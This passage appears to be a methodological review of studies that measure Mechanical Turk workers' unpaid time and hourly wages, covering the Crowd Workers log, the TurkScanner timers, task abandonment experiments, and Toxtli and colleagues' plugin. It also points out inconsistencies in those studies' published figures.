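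The true figure could be anywhere between these extremes, neither of which is likely. At the lower extreme, workers would have lost less time to returned tasks than to the gaps, so the published totals are not enough to show that returned tasks were the largest source of unpaid time.

Time spent on returned tasks was also very uneven across workers, with a mean of 17.2 hours and a median of 0.9 hours. The average worker returned 26.5% of their tasks, about twice the overall rate, so workers who did few tasks tended to return a larger share of them.

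The log did not record why workers returned tasks. Han, Roitero and colleagues (2019), in *All Those Wasted Hours*, asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers about tasks they had abandoned. In written answers, 62.5% mentioned that tasks took too long, the same share mentioned poor pay, and 24% poor instructions. About 30% usually gave up after previewing a task and reading the instructions, 54% after doing less than half of it, and only about 5% after getting further. These answers fit the short median time in the log better than the long average.

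Han and colleagues counted a task as abandoned if a worker left after previewing it, even without accepting it. The plugin started timing only when a worker accepted a task, so a worker who previewed ten HITs and accepted none would have no returned tasks in the log, although the previews took time.

### Gaps between tasks and rejected work

Hara and colleagues measured gaps by comparing the total session time at the two thresholds. Sessions totaled 98,427 hours with D at zero and 103,030 hours with D at one minute, so the gaps added 4,603 hours. The gaps averaged 104 minutes per worker over the whole period, with a median of 12 minutes.

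Most of these gaps were too short for a worker to search for another task. Raising the threshold to one minute joined about 1.9 million pairs of neighbouring sessions, so the average gap was less than nine seconds. Adams-Prassl explains that when a worker submitted a task from a batch, Mechanical Turk immediately sent them to the next one. Many of the gaps were therefore probably the time it took a page to load or a worker to accept another task. Hara and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell what workers were doing between tasks.

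The estimate leaves out almost all long searches. If a worker searched for 20 minutes before the first task of the day, that time fell outside every session. A two-minute search between tasks exceeded the threshold, so the method split the work into two sessions and dropped the full two minutes. The 4,603 hours are therefore a reasonable estimate of time in short gaps but a poor estimate of time spent looking for work.

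A longer threshold would include more searches, but also more breaks. Adams-Prassl found that mothers took an average of 1.33 minutes longer between tasks than fathers, but found no significant difference between men and women without children. Some of the longer gaps were probably spent looking after children. To distinguish childcare from searching, researchers needed to know what was on the screen, which a later plugin by Toxtli and colleagues recorded.

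Breaks in the middle of a task counted as working time. Adams-Prassl notes that this makes hourly pay look lower than it was, although the average task took only about two minutes, which left little time for long breaks. Timers that run only while the task's browser tab is active can remove some of this error.

Rejected tasks accounted for 0.7% of the time spent on tasks with a known outcome. The plugin collected outcomes by periodically checking the worker's account page, and it had them for only 29.6% of HITs. If the rest had the same rejection rate, workers would have lost about 700 hours to rejections. Even if the rate were several times higher, the loss would be well below the hours recorded for short gaps.

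The wage calculation probably counts some rejected work as paid. Hara and colleagues describe setting the reward to zero when a worker returned a task, but not when a requester rejected one. Few tasks were rejected, so this would have raised the estimated wages only slightly.

Hara and colleagues suggest that workers may have returned tasks when they feared that the requester would reject their work. If so, the threat of rejection caused some of the time lost to returned tasks, and the rejection rate is low partly because workers returned those tasks.

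### How much unpaid time lowered the wage

Hara and colleagues write that ignoring unpaid work raises the median wage from $1.77 to $3.18 and the mean from $3.13 to $6.19. These figures make it look as if unpaid work cut pay by almost half. Tunesi repeated the comparison but swapped the two higher figures, giving $6.19 as the median and $3.18 as the mean.

The comparison is misleading even with the labels in the right order, because the lower figures are wages per worker under the interval method, while the higher ones are wages per session under the cluster method with D at zero. Those sessions include returned tasks, so the higher figures also reflect unpaid work.

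Comparing only the figures per session does not solve the problem. The median session wage fell from $3.18 to $1.77 when the threshold rose from zero to one minute, although the gaps added less than 5% to working time. This happened mainly because the threshold changes what counts as a session. A run of 100 quick tasks counts as 100 sessions at a threshold of zero but as one session at a threshold of one minute, while an isolated task counts as one session at both. Just over half of all sessions at the one-minute threshold contained only one task, so isolated tasks influenced the median far more than they did at zero.

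The same thing happens in the invented example. With D at zero, the worker has three sessions, which pay $4.80, $3 and nothing per hour, so the median is $3. With D at one minute, the first two sessions, which are half a minute apart, merge into one that pays $4.14 per hour, and the median falls by almost a third, to $2.07. The worker's own hourly wage falls only from $3.75 to $3.64.

Wages per worker give a fairer comparison. Including the short gaps lowered the median by 6%, from $2.11 to $1.99. For returned tasks, the closest comparison is between wages per task. The median was $2.54 for all tasks and $3.31 without those that paid nothing, nearly all of which were returned. This comparison gives a task returned after five seconds the same weight as one that took an hour, so it does not show how much returned tasks lowered anyone's wage.

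Low rewards contributed more to low hourly wages than the unpaid time in the log did. The tasks workers submitted were open for about 52,600 to 98,200 hours, depending on how they overlapped. Workers earned $256,000 in total, or $2.61 to $4.86 per hour on submitted tasks. Even the higher figure, which leaves out all the returned tasks and gaps, is well below the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

### Whose work the log covered

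Workers chose whether to install the plugin, so those who did were not a random sample. Adams-Prassl notes that it suited less experienced workers, because those with enough technical skill could get most of its features from scripts that other workers had written. Hara and colleagues also thought the most experienced workers might not have been interested in it. The log did not record which workers used scripts to work faster. For both reasons, the wage estimates are probably too low for the most skilled workers.

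Callison-Burch's pilot study shows how much the choice of participants could matter. It tracked more than 77,000 HITs submitted by 110 people and found a median wage of $7.85 an hour, about four times that in the later study. Fifty of the participants were workers he had paid to take part, and up to 26 were students in his university crowdsourcing course. The pilot counted only submitted tasks, but that alone cannot explain the difference, because submitted tasks in the later log paid at most $4.86 an hour on average.

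The log also lacked workers' locations, which matters because pay differed so much between the United States and India. Adams-Prassl could not infer gender from first names for about a third of users. Many of the unmatched names appeared to be South Asian, and this group had lower hourly wages on average. The 96% of workers who earned less than $7.25 an hour may therefore include many people outside the United States, and the share among American workers could be considerably lower.

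## Comparing ways to time a single task

Hara and colleagues estimated wages by counting all the time a task was open as working time, which is accurate only if the worker starts at once and does nothing else until the task is finished. In 2018, another group of researchers timed each task in several ways and asked the workers which time was right.

### Why a paid task is hard to time

Workers often did other things while a task was open. *Diminished Control in Crowdsourcing* (Gould, Cox and Brumby, 2016) reports that online task workers switched to other tasks every five minutes on average. Lascau, Gould and colleagues (2019) give examples from Mechanical Turk, where a worker might leave a HIT to do another one, watch the queue of HITs or do something personal. They do not count a web search that the HIT requires as leaving it. A simple timer cannot tell the difference, because the HIT's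 tab goes into the background whether the worker is looking up an address for the task or reading the news.

Full-time workers may have been especially hard to time. Williams, Mark and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 of them and found that their scripts and plugins encouraged them to switch between tasks and do several at once. Workers who reserved HITs and did them in turn could leave one open for 20 minutes before starting it. Survey HITs were also hard to time because some contained little more than a link to another website, where the worker did nearly all the work.

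### Four timers for the same task

Saito, Chiang and colleagues (2019), in *TurkScanner*, recruited 84 Mechanical Turk workers to install a plugin and carry on working as usual for up to ten days in late October 2018. The workers submitted 9,155 HITs from 998 requesters. For each one, the plugin recorded three times:

- the time from acceptance to submission
- the part of that time when the HIT's browser tab was in focus
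- the time that the worker recorded with a start and stop button.

To remind workers to click the button that started the timer, the plugin covered each HIT with a black screen until they did, and it showed a red frame while the timer was running. It never ran the timers of two HITs at once. After each submission, workers used a pop-up window to choose the most accurate of the three times, or to type in a different one if they thought all three were wrong.

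An invented example shows how far apart the timers could be. Three HITs each pay $1 and take ten minutes of work, so each really pays $6 an hour:

| What happened | Acceptance to submission | Tab in focus | Button, used correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey with two minutes on the HIT page and eight on an outside site | 10 min, $6 an hour | 2 min, $30 an hour | 10 min, $6 an hour |
| Labelling, with three minutes of email in another tab and two minutes away from the desk | 15 min, $4 an hour | 12 min, $5 an hour | 10 min, $6 an hour |
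| HIT left open for 20 minutes while the worker finished others | 30 min, $2 an hour | 10 min, $6 an hour | 10 min, $6 an hour |

Saito and colleagues expected workers to choose the button most often, because they thought most workers would browse other sites or leave the computer during a task. Before analysing the choices, they removed records from workers who used automated scripts, records with abnormally short or long times, and most records from the three largest groups of HITs. For the remaining 7,608, workers chose as follows:

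| Time chosen as most accurate | HITs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance to submission | 3,802 | 50.0% |
| Start and stop button | 2,525 | 33.2% |
| Tab in focus | 748 | 9.8% |
| Typed in by the worker | 533 | 7.0% |

These shares exaggerate how much the timers disagreed. When workers chose the button, its time was within five seconds of the time from acceptance to submission in 72.5% of cases. With the 3,802 cases in the first row included, the time workers chose was within five seconds of the time from acceptance to submission for at least 74% of HITs. Saito's doctoral dissertation, *Fair-Trade Crowdsourcing* (2020), found similar results in a slightly smaller set of 7,303 records, and suggested that workers who chose the button when the two times were this close probably had no strong reason to.

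This is some evidence that the simple interval was accurate for most submitted tasks, but the button was rarely an independent check. Workers started the timer on 7,037 HITs and never stopped it on 6,948 of them. A timer that runs from the start of a task until submission includes every break, just as the simple interval does.

Workers stopped the timer on only 89 of the 7,608 HITs. The HITs took about 35,000 minutes in total, so if workers switched away every five minutes, as Gould and colleagues found, they would have done so about 7,000 times. The comparison is rough because the two studies involved different tasks, and workers may have taken few breaks because half the HITs took less than two and a half minutes. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that many workers left the timer running when they turned to something else. The researchers could not check this because the plugin did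 not track mouse movements or typing.

Agreement on most HITs is also weak evidence of agreement on total working time. A single HIT left open for an hour adds more error than 100 HITs that are each wrong by five seconds. Saito and colleagues do not report the size of the larger differences. Even five seconds matters for the shortest tasks. Workers finished 884 of the HITs in less than 15 seconds, and adding five seconds to a ten-second task cuts its hourly wage by a third.

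The median HIT paid $4.23 an hour, and 29.8% of HITs paid more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. The median is higher than the $3.31 for paid tasks in the Crowd Workers log, but Saito and colleagues had removed much of the repetitive batch work, and the two groups of workers were different. Participants may also have done more short tasks than usual because they received a bonus of at least five cents for each HIT they timed, while a HIT of median length at the median wage paid only about 17 cents.

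### Predicting how long a task would take

Saito and colleagues collected these times to train a model that could estimate a HIT's hourly wage before anyone had done it. Callison-Burch's plugin could only average the times of workers who had already finished a HIT, and by then other workers might have taken the best HITs.

The model predicted working time using gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds together many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its 148 inputs included the reward, the time limit, the number of words on the page, the requester's ratings on sites such as Turkopticon, and the worker's experience. Dividing the reward by the predicted time gave the hourly wage.

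For 69.6% of HITs, the predicted hourly wage was within 75% of the actual wage. This is a loose standard, since any prediction from $2 to $14 would pass for a HIT that paid $8 an hour. When the researchers sorted working times into 15 ranges, the model put only 17% of HITs in the correct range. It tended to overestimate the time for tasks that took less than a minute and underestimate it for those that took more than ten minutes.

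The model also underestimated the pay of many HITs worth more than about $15 an hour. Most of these were surveys on outside sites or pages that loaded their content with JavaScript, so the HIT page contained little for the model to analyse. A worker relying on the predictions could have missed some of the best-paid work.

The test was also easier than the model's intended use, which was to predict the time for a new task. Saito and colleagues tested the model on workers whose records they had not used in training, but the training data could have included other workers' records of the same group of HITs. In later tests, they kept each group of HITs entirely in either the training set or the test set, which is closer to the intended use.

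### Which errors workers would accept

Saito and colleagues later asked workers how large an error they would tolerate. *MicroLapse*, a short paper from 2019, used 60,760 answers from 660 workers. *Predicting the Working Time of Microtasks* (Saito, Chiang and colleagues, 2019) expanded this to 91,060 answers from 875 workers.

Each question gave a predicted and an actual time for an imaginary HIT, and asked whether the difference was acceptable. In one version, the worker had accepted the HIT and it took longer than predicted. In the other, the worker had turned it down and then learned that someone else had finished it faster. The researchers treated an error as tolerable if at least half of the workers accepted it. For HITs that took longer than predicted, they fitted this curve, with times in seconds:

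longest tolerable overrun = 164.3 × ln(predicted time + 173.1) − 780.5

Workers would thus accept an overrun of almost two minutes on a HIT predicted to take one minute, and about five minutes on one predicted to take ten. By this standard, 73.6% of the best model's predictions were tolerable. The figure was 79.1% for HITs that took up to eight and a half minutes but 31% for longer ones, where workers lost more time to a bad prediction.

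A prediction that workers found tolerable could still be badly wrong about pay. A HIT predicted to take one minute and pay $12 an hour would pay about $4 an hour if it took almost three minutes. Saito left rewards out of the questions so that workers' individual wage targets would not affect their answers. The results therefore describe workers' tolerance for errors in predicted time, and do not establish that the predictions were accurate enough for choosing well-paid tasks.

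### Tasks that workers abandoned

The TurkScanner data covered only submitted HITs, but misjudged working times also commonly led workers to give up on HITs. In a survey of Mechanical Turk workers that Saito reports, the most important reason for avoiding or returning a HIT was that it took too much time for the pay. 44% of respondents said having to return a HIT was very or extremely time-consuming, compared with 30% who said this about finding HITs.

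Han and colleagues measured abandoned work from the requester's side. Besides their survey, they posted a large job on Figure Eight (formerly CrowdFlower), because workers there reported abandoning tasks more often than those on Mechanical Turk. Each task asked a worker to judge how relevant eight documents were to a topic and to justify each judgment in writing. Code in the task page logged each step to the researchers' own server, so the researchers could see what workers had done even if the workers never submitted anything.

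Workers submitted 7,067 tasks and abandoned 11,563, or 62% of the total. The abandoned tasks took 616 hours. *The Impact of Task Abandonment in Crowdsourcing* (Han, Roitero and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the study, reports 1,693 hours for the submitted tasks, so abandoned tasks took up 27% of all the time workers spent on the job. This share is much smaller than the share of tasks abandoned because two-thirds of those who gave up did so before judging any documents. Abandoned tasks took about three minutes on average, compared with about 14 for submitted ones.

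Some of these workers did not really choose to leave. The task checked their answers after the eighth document, and anyone who failed had to revise their judgments, with a limit of three attempts. Workers abandoned 2,155 tasks after judging all eight documents at least once. If they spent a minute on each document, they lost about 287 hours, nearly half the total time lost. For these workers, the result was much like a rejection, but the platform did not record it as one.

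A smaller experiment confirmed that the checks greatly increased abandonment. With six documents, a reward of 30 cents and no checks, 47% of workers abandoned the task. Cutting the reward to 10 cents raised this to 52%, while adding checks raised it to 92%. Han and colleagues caution that their checks also affected the main study's results, and that the results do not generalise to other kinds of task.

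Later studies that used the same definition of abandonment also found high rates. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), where workers assessed the truth of public statements, 52% of 681 workers abandoned the task, 18% failed the checks too many times and 29% finished. Counting failures separately avoids treating workers who failed the checks as if they had lost interest. In a similar task in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), 98% of the workers who left did so after the first statement.

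### What each kind of log missed

These rates are much higher than the 12.8% of tasks that workers returned in the Crowd Workers log, but the figures measure different things. Hara and colleagues tracked workers across many requesters' tasks, most of them short. Han and colleagues tracked everyone who opened one long, demanding task and counted people who left after a preview, whom the Crowd Workers plugin did not record.

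A requester's log could also help separate work from idle time. If a worker gave up a task of judging documents after 40 minutes, the log would show whether they had judged seven or none. But it covered only one requester's tasks, so researchers could not use it to calculate the worker's hourly wage.

The two methods probably make opposite errors in measuring lost time. Hara and colleagues' total for returned tasks is probably too high because it includes idle time. Han and colleagues' 616 hours may be too low because they calculated time from workers' actions on the page, such as opening a document or submitting a judgment. If a worker read a document for three minutes and then closed the page, no later action marked the end of those three minutes.

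Neither study separated tasks that timed out from tasks workers gave up. On Figure Eight, where the default limit was 30 minutes, a worker who ran out of time on a third attempt could look the same in the log as one who had lost patience. Toxtli and colleagues, whose plugin reused Saito and colleagues' timers, measured time-outs separately and found that workers lost a median of 4.5 minutes a day to them.

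## The browser plugin that recorded unpaid activities

Toxtli and colleagues built a browser plugin that recorded what workers did on Mechanical Turk between tasks, which neither the Crowd Workers log nor Saito and colleagues' timers covered. The plugin timed HITs much as Saito and colleagues had, and also timed visits to Mechanical Turk's other pages, such as the list of available HITs and the earnings page. From a week of these records, Toxtli and colleagues estimated that a third of working time was unpaid.

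Toxtli and colleagues published the study in 2021 in *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*. According to Millar's *Faculty research on AI and invisible labor honored for critical real-world impact*, it won an award for real-world impact. Saiph Savage, one of the researchers, hoped that workers could take the 33% figure to policymakers. Other researchers have quoted the figure, including Meluso and colleagues, who write that Mechanical Turk workers spend nearly a third of their time on invisible tasks. The study's tables contain several errors, some of which affect the estimated wages more than they affect the 33% figure.

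### How the plugin classified time

The plugin, a Chrome extension, had two parts. The main one, a page crawler, identified which Mechanical Turk page a worker was using and matched it to an activity. For example, it classed a worker on the main list of HITs as searching and one on the message form as writing to a requester. The plugin timed each visit from when the worker opened or switched to the page until they closed it or moved to another tab.

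The plugin counted time on a page only while the page was in focus and the worker was moving the mouse, scrolling, clicking or typing. It did not record what workers typed. For example, a worker might scroll through HITs for three minutes, spend five minutes on Reddit reading about a requester, and then look through a preview of one of that requester's HITs for a minute. The plugin would record three minutes of searching, one minute of previewing, and nothing for Reddit.

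This rule prevented two pages from counting at once and excluded pages that workers left open in the background. But people also read without touching the mouse, so a timer has to keep running for a while after each movement. A ten-second limit would miss most of a minute's careful reading, while a five-minute limit would count short breaks away from the computer. Toxtli and colleagues mention a time window for activity on HIT pages but do not report its length.

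The plugin's other part ran in the background and every 30 seconds checked the worker's task queue, which listed the HITs they had accepted but not yet submitted. The checks helped it track HITs that workers did on other websites and detect when a worker had several open. Most HITs took less than a minute, so a worker could accept and submit one between two checks. When that happened, the plugin had to rely on the page crawler.

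Nearly all workers (96%) accepted several HITs at around the same time and then worked through them, which Toxtli and colleagues call multitasking. The median group contained three HITs and the largest 689. Toxtli and colleagues used an approach similar to Saito and colleagues' to avoid counting overlapping minutes twice, but do not explain the calculation. They excluded batches that took more than a day (0.6% of the sample).

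They sorted unpaid activities into four categories, drawn largely from the interviews in *Ghost Work*:

| Category | Activity | What the plugin detected |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervigilance | Watching requesters' profiles | A requester's profile page |
| Hypervigilance | Searching all HITs | The main list, unfiltered |
| Hypervigilance | Searching filtered HITs | The main list with a search filter |
| Hypervigilance | Managing accepted HITs | The task queue |
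| Hypervigilance | Checking qualifications | The worker's qualifications page |
| Lack of guidance | Starting and returning a HIT | A click on the return button |
| Lack of guidance | Writing to a requester | The message form |
| Lack of guidance | Reading a HIT's details | A click on "More Info" |
| Lack of guidance | Previewing a HIT | A HIT in preview mode |
| Lack of guidance | Reading platform help | The support pages |
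| Payments | Checking the dashboard | The worker's dashboard |
| Payments | Working on a HIT that timed out | An end time at or after the deadline, and no payment |
| Payments | Viewing earnings | The earnings pages |
| General logistics | Logging in | A login |

The plugin detected pages and clicks, so the researchers inferred why workers did each activity. They classified returned HITs as lack of guidance because workers often find that a task differs from its description, but they note that workers also return HITs they lack the skills for or do not enjoy. They also acknowledge that previewing could have been classified as hypervigilance. These choices affect the category totals but not the overall unpaid time.

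The list of unpaid activities does not include rejected HITs. The plugin presumably counted the time workers spent on them as paid, which would make the unpaid share too low. The effect was probably small, since requesters rejected less than 1% of the HITs with a known outcome in the Crowd Workers log.

Time spent on breaks and reading instructions counted as neither paid nor unpaid. Toxtli and colleagues assumed that a worker was reading instructions from accepting a HIT until first interacting with it, for example by pressing a key. This is reasonable when a worker starts a HIT at once, but a worker who reserved ten HITs might not reach the last one for half an hour, and that half-hour would count as reading.

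### One week with 100 workers

Toxtli and colleagues recruited 100 workers through a HIT and through mailing lists of people who had taken part in their earlier studies. Of these, 45 lived in India, 41 in the United States, five in Brazil, three in Italy and six elsewhere. The group included 73 men and 27 women, and the median age was 30. The researchers paid each worker $10.

Participants first answered a survey about themselves and about how much time they thought they spent on unpaid activities. They then installed the plugin and worked as normal for a week. The researchers also asked them to look at the plugin's dashboard, which graphed the time they had spent on each activity that day. At the end, participants rated the plugin's accuracy.

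The graphs let participants notice mistakes, but they could also have changed participants' behaviour. Someone who learns that they spent 20 minutes checking their earnings might check less the next day. The study had no comparison group without graphs, so it could not measure any such effect.

The workers completed 40,903 HITs during the week:

| Measure | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| HITs in the week | 185 | 3,168 |
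| HITs per day | 30 | 1,149 |
| Paid time per day | 67 minutes | 7 hours 36 minutes |
| Unpaid time per day | 33 minutes | 5 hours 31 minutes |
| Earnings in the week | $55.39 | $542.06 |
| Earnings per day | $8.07 | $178.62 |

The 33% figure matches the two medians for daily time, since 33 ÷ (33 + 67) is 33%. Most of these people worked on Mechanical Turk for only an hour or two a day. Workers with more paid time tended to have more unpaid time, but the rank correlation was only 0.28 (where 1 would mean that the two always rose together). Someone who worked eight hours a day may therefore not have spent a third of that time on unpaid activities.

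To calculate wages, Toxtli and colleagues took each worker's income for a day from Mechanical Turk's dashboard, which included bonuses, and divided it by the hours spent on HITs:

hourly wage for a day = income that day ÷ hours spent on HITs that day

"Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work" reports a median hourly wage of $3.76 for 100 workers, based on wages calculated for each day. Adding unpaid time to the hours lowered the median to $2.83.

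That is a fall of 25%, not 33%. Taking 33% off $3.76 would give $2.52. Three invented workers show how medians can produce this pattern without any mistake:

| Worker | Wage per paid hour | Unpaid share | Wage per hour, paid and unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00 | 50% | $1.00 |
| B | $4.00 | 25% | $3.00 |
| C | $6.00 | 33% | $4.00 |
| Median | $4.00 | 33% | $3.00 |

Worker B has the median wage in both columns, so the median wage falls by B's unpaid share of 25%, even though Worker C has the median unpaid share. The difference between $2.52 and $2.83 is therefore not evidence of an error. But it would be inaccurate to say the study found that unpaid work cut the median wage by a third.

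### What took up the unpaid time

By median time, payments were the largest category. By mean time, hypervigilance took twice as long as payments:

| Category | Median minutes per day | Mean minutes per day |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 13 | 14 |
| Hypervigilance | 11 | 28 |
| Lack of guidance | 6 | 16 |
| General logistics | 1 | 1 |

Toxtli and colleagues call payments the most time-consuming category and emphasise the medians, which describe a typical worker. The mean is more relevant to the group's total hours, because it equals the total divided by the number of workers or days. A minority who spent hours watching for work would raise the mean for hypervigilance but leave the median almost unchanged.

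The same table lists a median of three minutes for breaks, although the researchers had decided not to count breaks as unpaid. If the daily total includes those minutes, the true median would be about 30 minutes rather than 33, and the unpaid share would be about 31%.

The individual activities with a median of at least half a minute were:

| Activity | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Workers who did it |
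|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working on HITs that timed out | 4.5 | 32.3 | 1.5 | 37% |
| Starting and returning HITs | 4.2 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 92% |
| Checking the dashboard | 2.8 | 10.6 | 16.3 | 97% |
| Writing to requesters | 1.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 51% |
| Watching requesters' profiles | 1.1 | 15.0 | 12.9 | 69% |
| Searching all HITs | 0.9 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 96% |
| Managing accepted HITs | 0.7 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 93% |
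| Previewing HITs | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 66% |
| Viewing earnings | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 85% |
| Searching filtered HITs | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 46% |

These medians must leave out workers who never did the activity. Only 37% of workers had a HIT time out, so the median for all 100 would be zero. The 4.5 minutes a day that Toxtli and colleagues give for time-outs is therefore the median among workers who had them. Returned HITs took almost as long and affected nearly everyone, so they are more likely than time-outs to be a typical worker's largest source of unpaid time.

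The researchers looked more closely at the workers who lost the most time to each of these activities. Those with the most time-outs tended to reserve many HITs at once and not reach some of them before the deadline. Those who returned the most HITs seemed to try tasks out before deciding whether to keep them. Those who spent the longest on requesters' profiles went through several in turn, apparently to check for anything new.

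The plugin recorded little time spent searching for tasks, although workers in interviews and on forums described the search for decent ones as one of the main burdens of the job. Workers spent a median of less than a minute a day on the main list of HITs, and those who used filters spent half a minute on filtered lists. Some searching took place on requesters' profiles, but much of the rest may have happened where the plugin did not record it.

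### Differences between workers

Toxtli and colleagues compared unpaid time across several groups. The times and earnings below are daily medians, and each p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ:

| Group | Workers | Paid minutes | Unpaid minutes | Unpaid share | Earnings | p-value for unpaid minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
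| Masters | 21 | 97 | 24 | 20% | $13.80 | 0.00 |
| Not Masters | 79 | 58 | 43 | 43% | $5.50 | 0.00 |
| United States | 41 | 88 | 27 | 23% | $11.90 | 0.07 |
| India | 45 | 42 | 35 | 45% | $4.00 | 0.07 |
| Women | 27 | 62 | 42 | 40% | $8.20 | 0.04 |
| Men | 73 | 53 | 28 | 35% | $5.50 | 0.04 |
| Used tools | 79 | 63 | 37 | 37% | $6.80 | 0.01 |
| Did not use tools | 21 | 33 | 21 | 39% | $3.10 | 0.01 |
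| Often multitasked | 42 | 64 | 28 | 30% | $6.70 | 0.32 |
| Rarely multitasked | 58 | 48 | 32 | 40% | $5.40 | 0.32 |

The difference between Masters and other workers is the best supported, and the only one that would clearly remain significant after a standard correction for running seven tests, which would require a p-value below about 0.007. Toxtli and colleagues report no such correction. They classed workers as Masters if they completed at least one HIT reserved for Masters during the study, so a Master who did only ordinary HITs that week would be in the wrong group.

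Masters may have been better at finding work or had access to HITs with less competition. They may also have been more likely to live in the United States, where workers had a similar unpaid share. Toxtli and colleagues tested each characteristic separately, so their results cannot distinguish the effect of Masters status from that of location.

The tests compared minutes of unpaid work rather than its share of working time. This choice matters most when comparing people who used tools with those who didn't. Tool users did 16 more minutes of unpaid work a day, but they also did 30 more minutes of paid work, and their unpaid share was slightly lower. The significant difference in their unpaid minutes therefore mainly reflects longer working days. Women also did more of both kinds of work than men, but their unpaid share was higher too.

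The remaining comparisons are weaker because they involve small groups. Workers from countries where English is not the main language differed significantly from the rest (p = 0.02), but only 14 participants lived outside India and the United States, and not all of them were in this group. The five Brazilians had an unpaid share of 81%, and the three Italians 57%. Toxtli and colleagues found no significant difference between workers with and without disabilities (p = 0.64), but only seven participants had disabilities.

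They also write that workers who did HITs in batches did 9.6% less invisible work. That figure is the difference in percentage points between the multitasking groups' shares of unpaid time, and the difference in unpaid minutes was not significant. The study provides little evidence that batches save searching time, though they plausibly do.

### Errors in the published figures

Some of the overall medians are inconsistent with the group medians. When every worker belongs to one of two groups, the overall median must lie between the two groups' medians. The overall median for paid time is given as 67 minutes a day, but the median was 53 for men and 62 for women. The overall medians for paid time, unpaid time and daily earnings are also each higher than the corresponding medians for both multitasking groups.

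The same rule limits what the correct overall figures can be. The overall median for paid time is at most 62 minutes, based on the figures for men and women, and at least 58, based on those for Masters and other workers. The figures for the multitasking groups limit unpaid time to between 28 and 32 minutes. Together, these limits give an unpaid share of 31% to 36%, using the method Toxtli and colleagues used for groups. If the group figures are right, the published 33% is still about right, although the minutes used to calculate it are wrong.

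The published wage of $3.76 an hour is hard to reconcile with the figures for daily earnings and paid time. At that rate, a worker would need 129 minutes to earn the median of $8.07 a day, but the median paid time was 67 minutes. Dividing the median earnings by the median paid time gives $7.23 an hour. This division does not necessarily give the median wage, and a gap this large could arise if the people with the shortest days had very high hourly pay and those with the longest days very low pay. But the same division gives $6.23 for men, $7.94 for women, $8.11 for Americans and $5.71 for Indians. The published wages need checking against the raw data because the results for all these large groups are well above $3.76.

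Several rows in the table of activities also each contain at least one figure that is wrong or comes from a different set of records. The mean and median of a set of numbers can never be more than one standard deviation apart, but for timed-out HITs they are 27.8 minutes apart, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The rows for requesters' profiles and filtered searches have the same problem, as does the row for checking qualifications, which has a mean of 0.4, a median of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.0.

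The mean of 32.3 minutes for time-outs could have a misplaced decimal point. If it were 3.23, the row would fit the rule, and the means for the three payment activities would add up to 14.7 minutes, close to the 14 minutes in the category table. With 32.3, they add up to almost 44. This is a guess. If the mean covers only the 37% of workers who had time-outs, the average loss across all workers was about 12 minutes a day using 32.3, or little more than one minute using 3.23.

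The standard deviations of the category totals also look wrong. A total's standard deviation cannot exceed the sum of its parts' standard deviations. In the "lack of guidance" category, the standard deviations of the activities add up to 13.8 minutes, but that of the total is 62.1 minutes. The researchers may have calculated some figures from each worker's typical day and others from individual days, which vary more. That could also explain why the overall medians are inconsistent with the medians for groups.

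The figures for tool use also conflict. Toxtli and colleagues write that 86% of Masters and 57% of other workers used tools, or about 63 people, but their table lists 79. They also write that tool users earned $1.30 more a day, while the table shows a difference of $3.70. The $1.30 matches the gap between the multitasking groups, so they may have read the wrong row.

Toxtli and colleagues also prepared a version of the paper in the journal's format, which is held in the US National Science Foundation's public repository. It has the same tables and inconsistencies as the preprint. In both versions, they promised to release the plugin and anonymised data on publication. Recalculating the results from each worker's daily records could resolve most of these questions.

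### Workers' guesses and their rating of the plugin

Before the week began, workers estimated that they spent a median of two hours a day on unpaid activities. Toxtli and colleagues concluded that most workers overestimated. They measured each worker's error as follows:

relative error = 1 − (estimated unpaid time ÷ recorded unpaid time)

The median error was −0.14, meaning the estimate was 14% above the recorded time. This does not fit the other results. A worker who guessed two hours would have an error of −2.6 if the recorded time was 33 minutes, and −0.14 if it was about 1 hour 45 minutes.

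The researchers also grouped workers by how they felt about the amount of unpaid work they did:

| Opinion of own unpaid time | Workers | Median guess | Median "actual" time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far too much | 25% | 3 hours 4 minutes | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| Too much | 38% | 2 hours 3 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Adequate | 29% | 1 hour 50 minutes | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Too little | 5% | 1 hour 15 minutes | 56 minutes |
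| Far too little | 3% | 1 hour | 40 minutes |

Every median in the last column is above 33 minutes, so the median for all workers cannot be 33. If these times are correct, workers did far more unpaid work than the main result suggests. If a worker did 67 minutes of paid work and the 1 hour 40 minutes of unpaid work recorded for the largest group, the unpaid share would be 60%.

The error is more likely to be in this table, because the results by category and by group both fit an unpaid time of about half an hour. The largest group's 1 hour 40 minutes happens to equal 67 plus 33 minutes, so the "actual" column may contain all working time, paid and unpaid. If so, Toxtli and colleagues compared guesses about unpaid work with records of all work, and the guesses were more than three times the actual unpaid time, rather than 14% too high.

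The guesses exceeded the records on either reading, but this does not show that workers misjudged their time. The survey asked about searching, checking the dashboard, messaging and time-outs, and workers could reasonably have included forum searches or time spent waiting for a HIT, neither of which the plugin would have recorded. The guesses also described workers' usual habits, while the plugin covered one week. Toxtli and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious way of measuring unpaid time may have contributed to the difference.

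The only direct check on the plugin's accuracy was a rating by workers at the end of the week, with a median of 4 out of 5. This rating is some evidence against obvious failures, such as recording nothing on a day when someone worked for hours. It provides little evidence about smaller errors, because few people know whether they spent 30 or 45 minutes on unpaid activities.

The accuracy rating also seems inconsistent with the workers' guesses. They thought they did two hours of unpaid work a day, but after a week of looking at graphs that typically showed about half an hour, they rated the graphs as accurate. They may have decided that their guesses were wrong, or they may have rated the graphs favourably because the researchers were paying them. A better test would have compared the plugin's records with screen recordings from a few volunteers.

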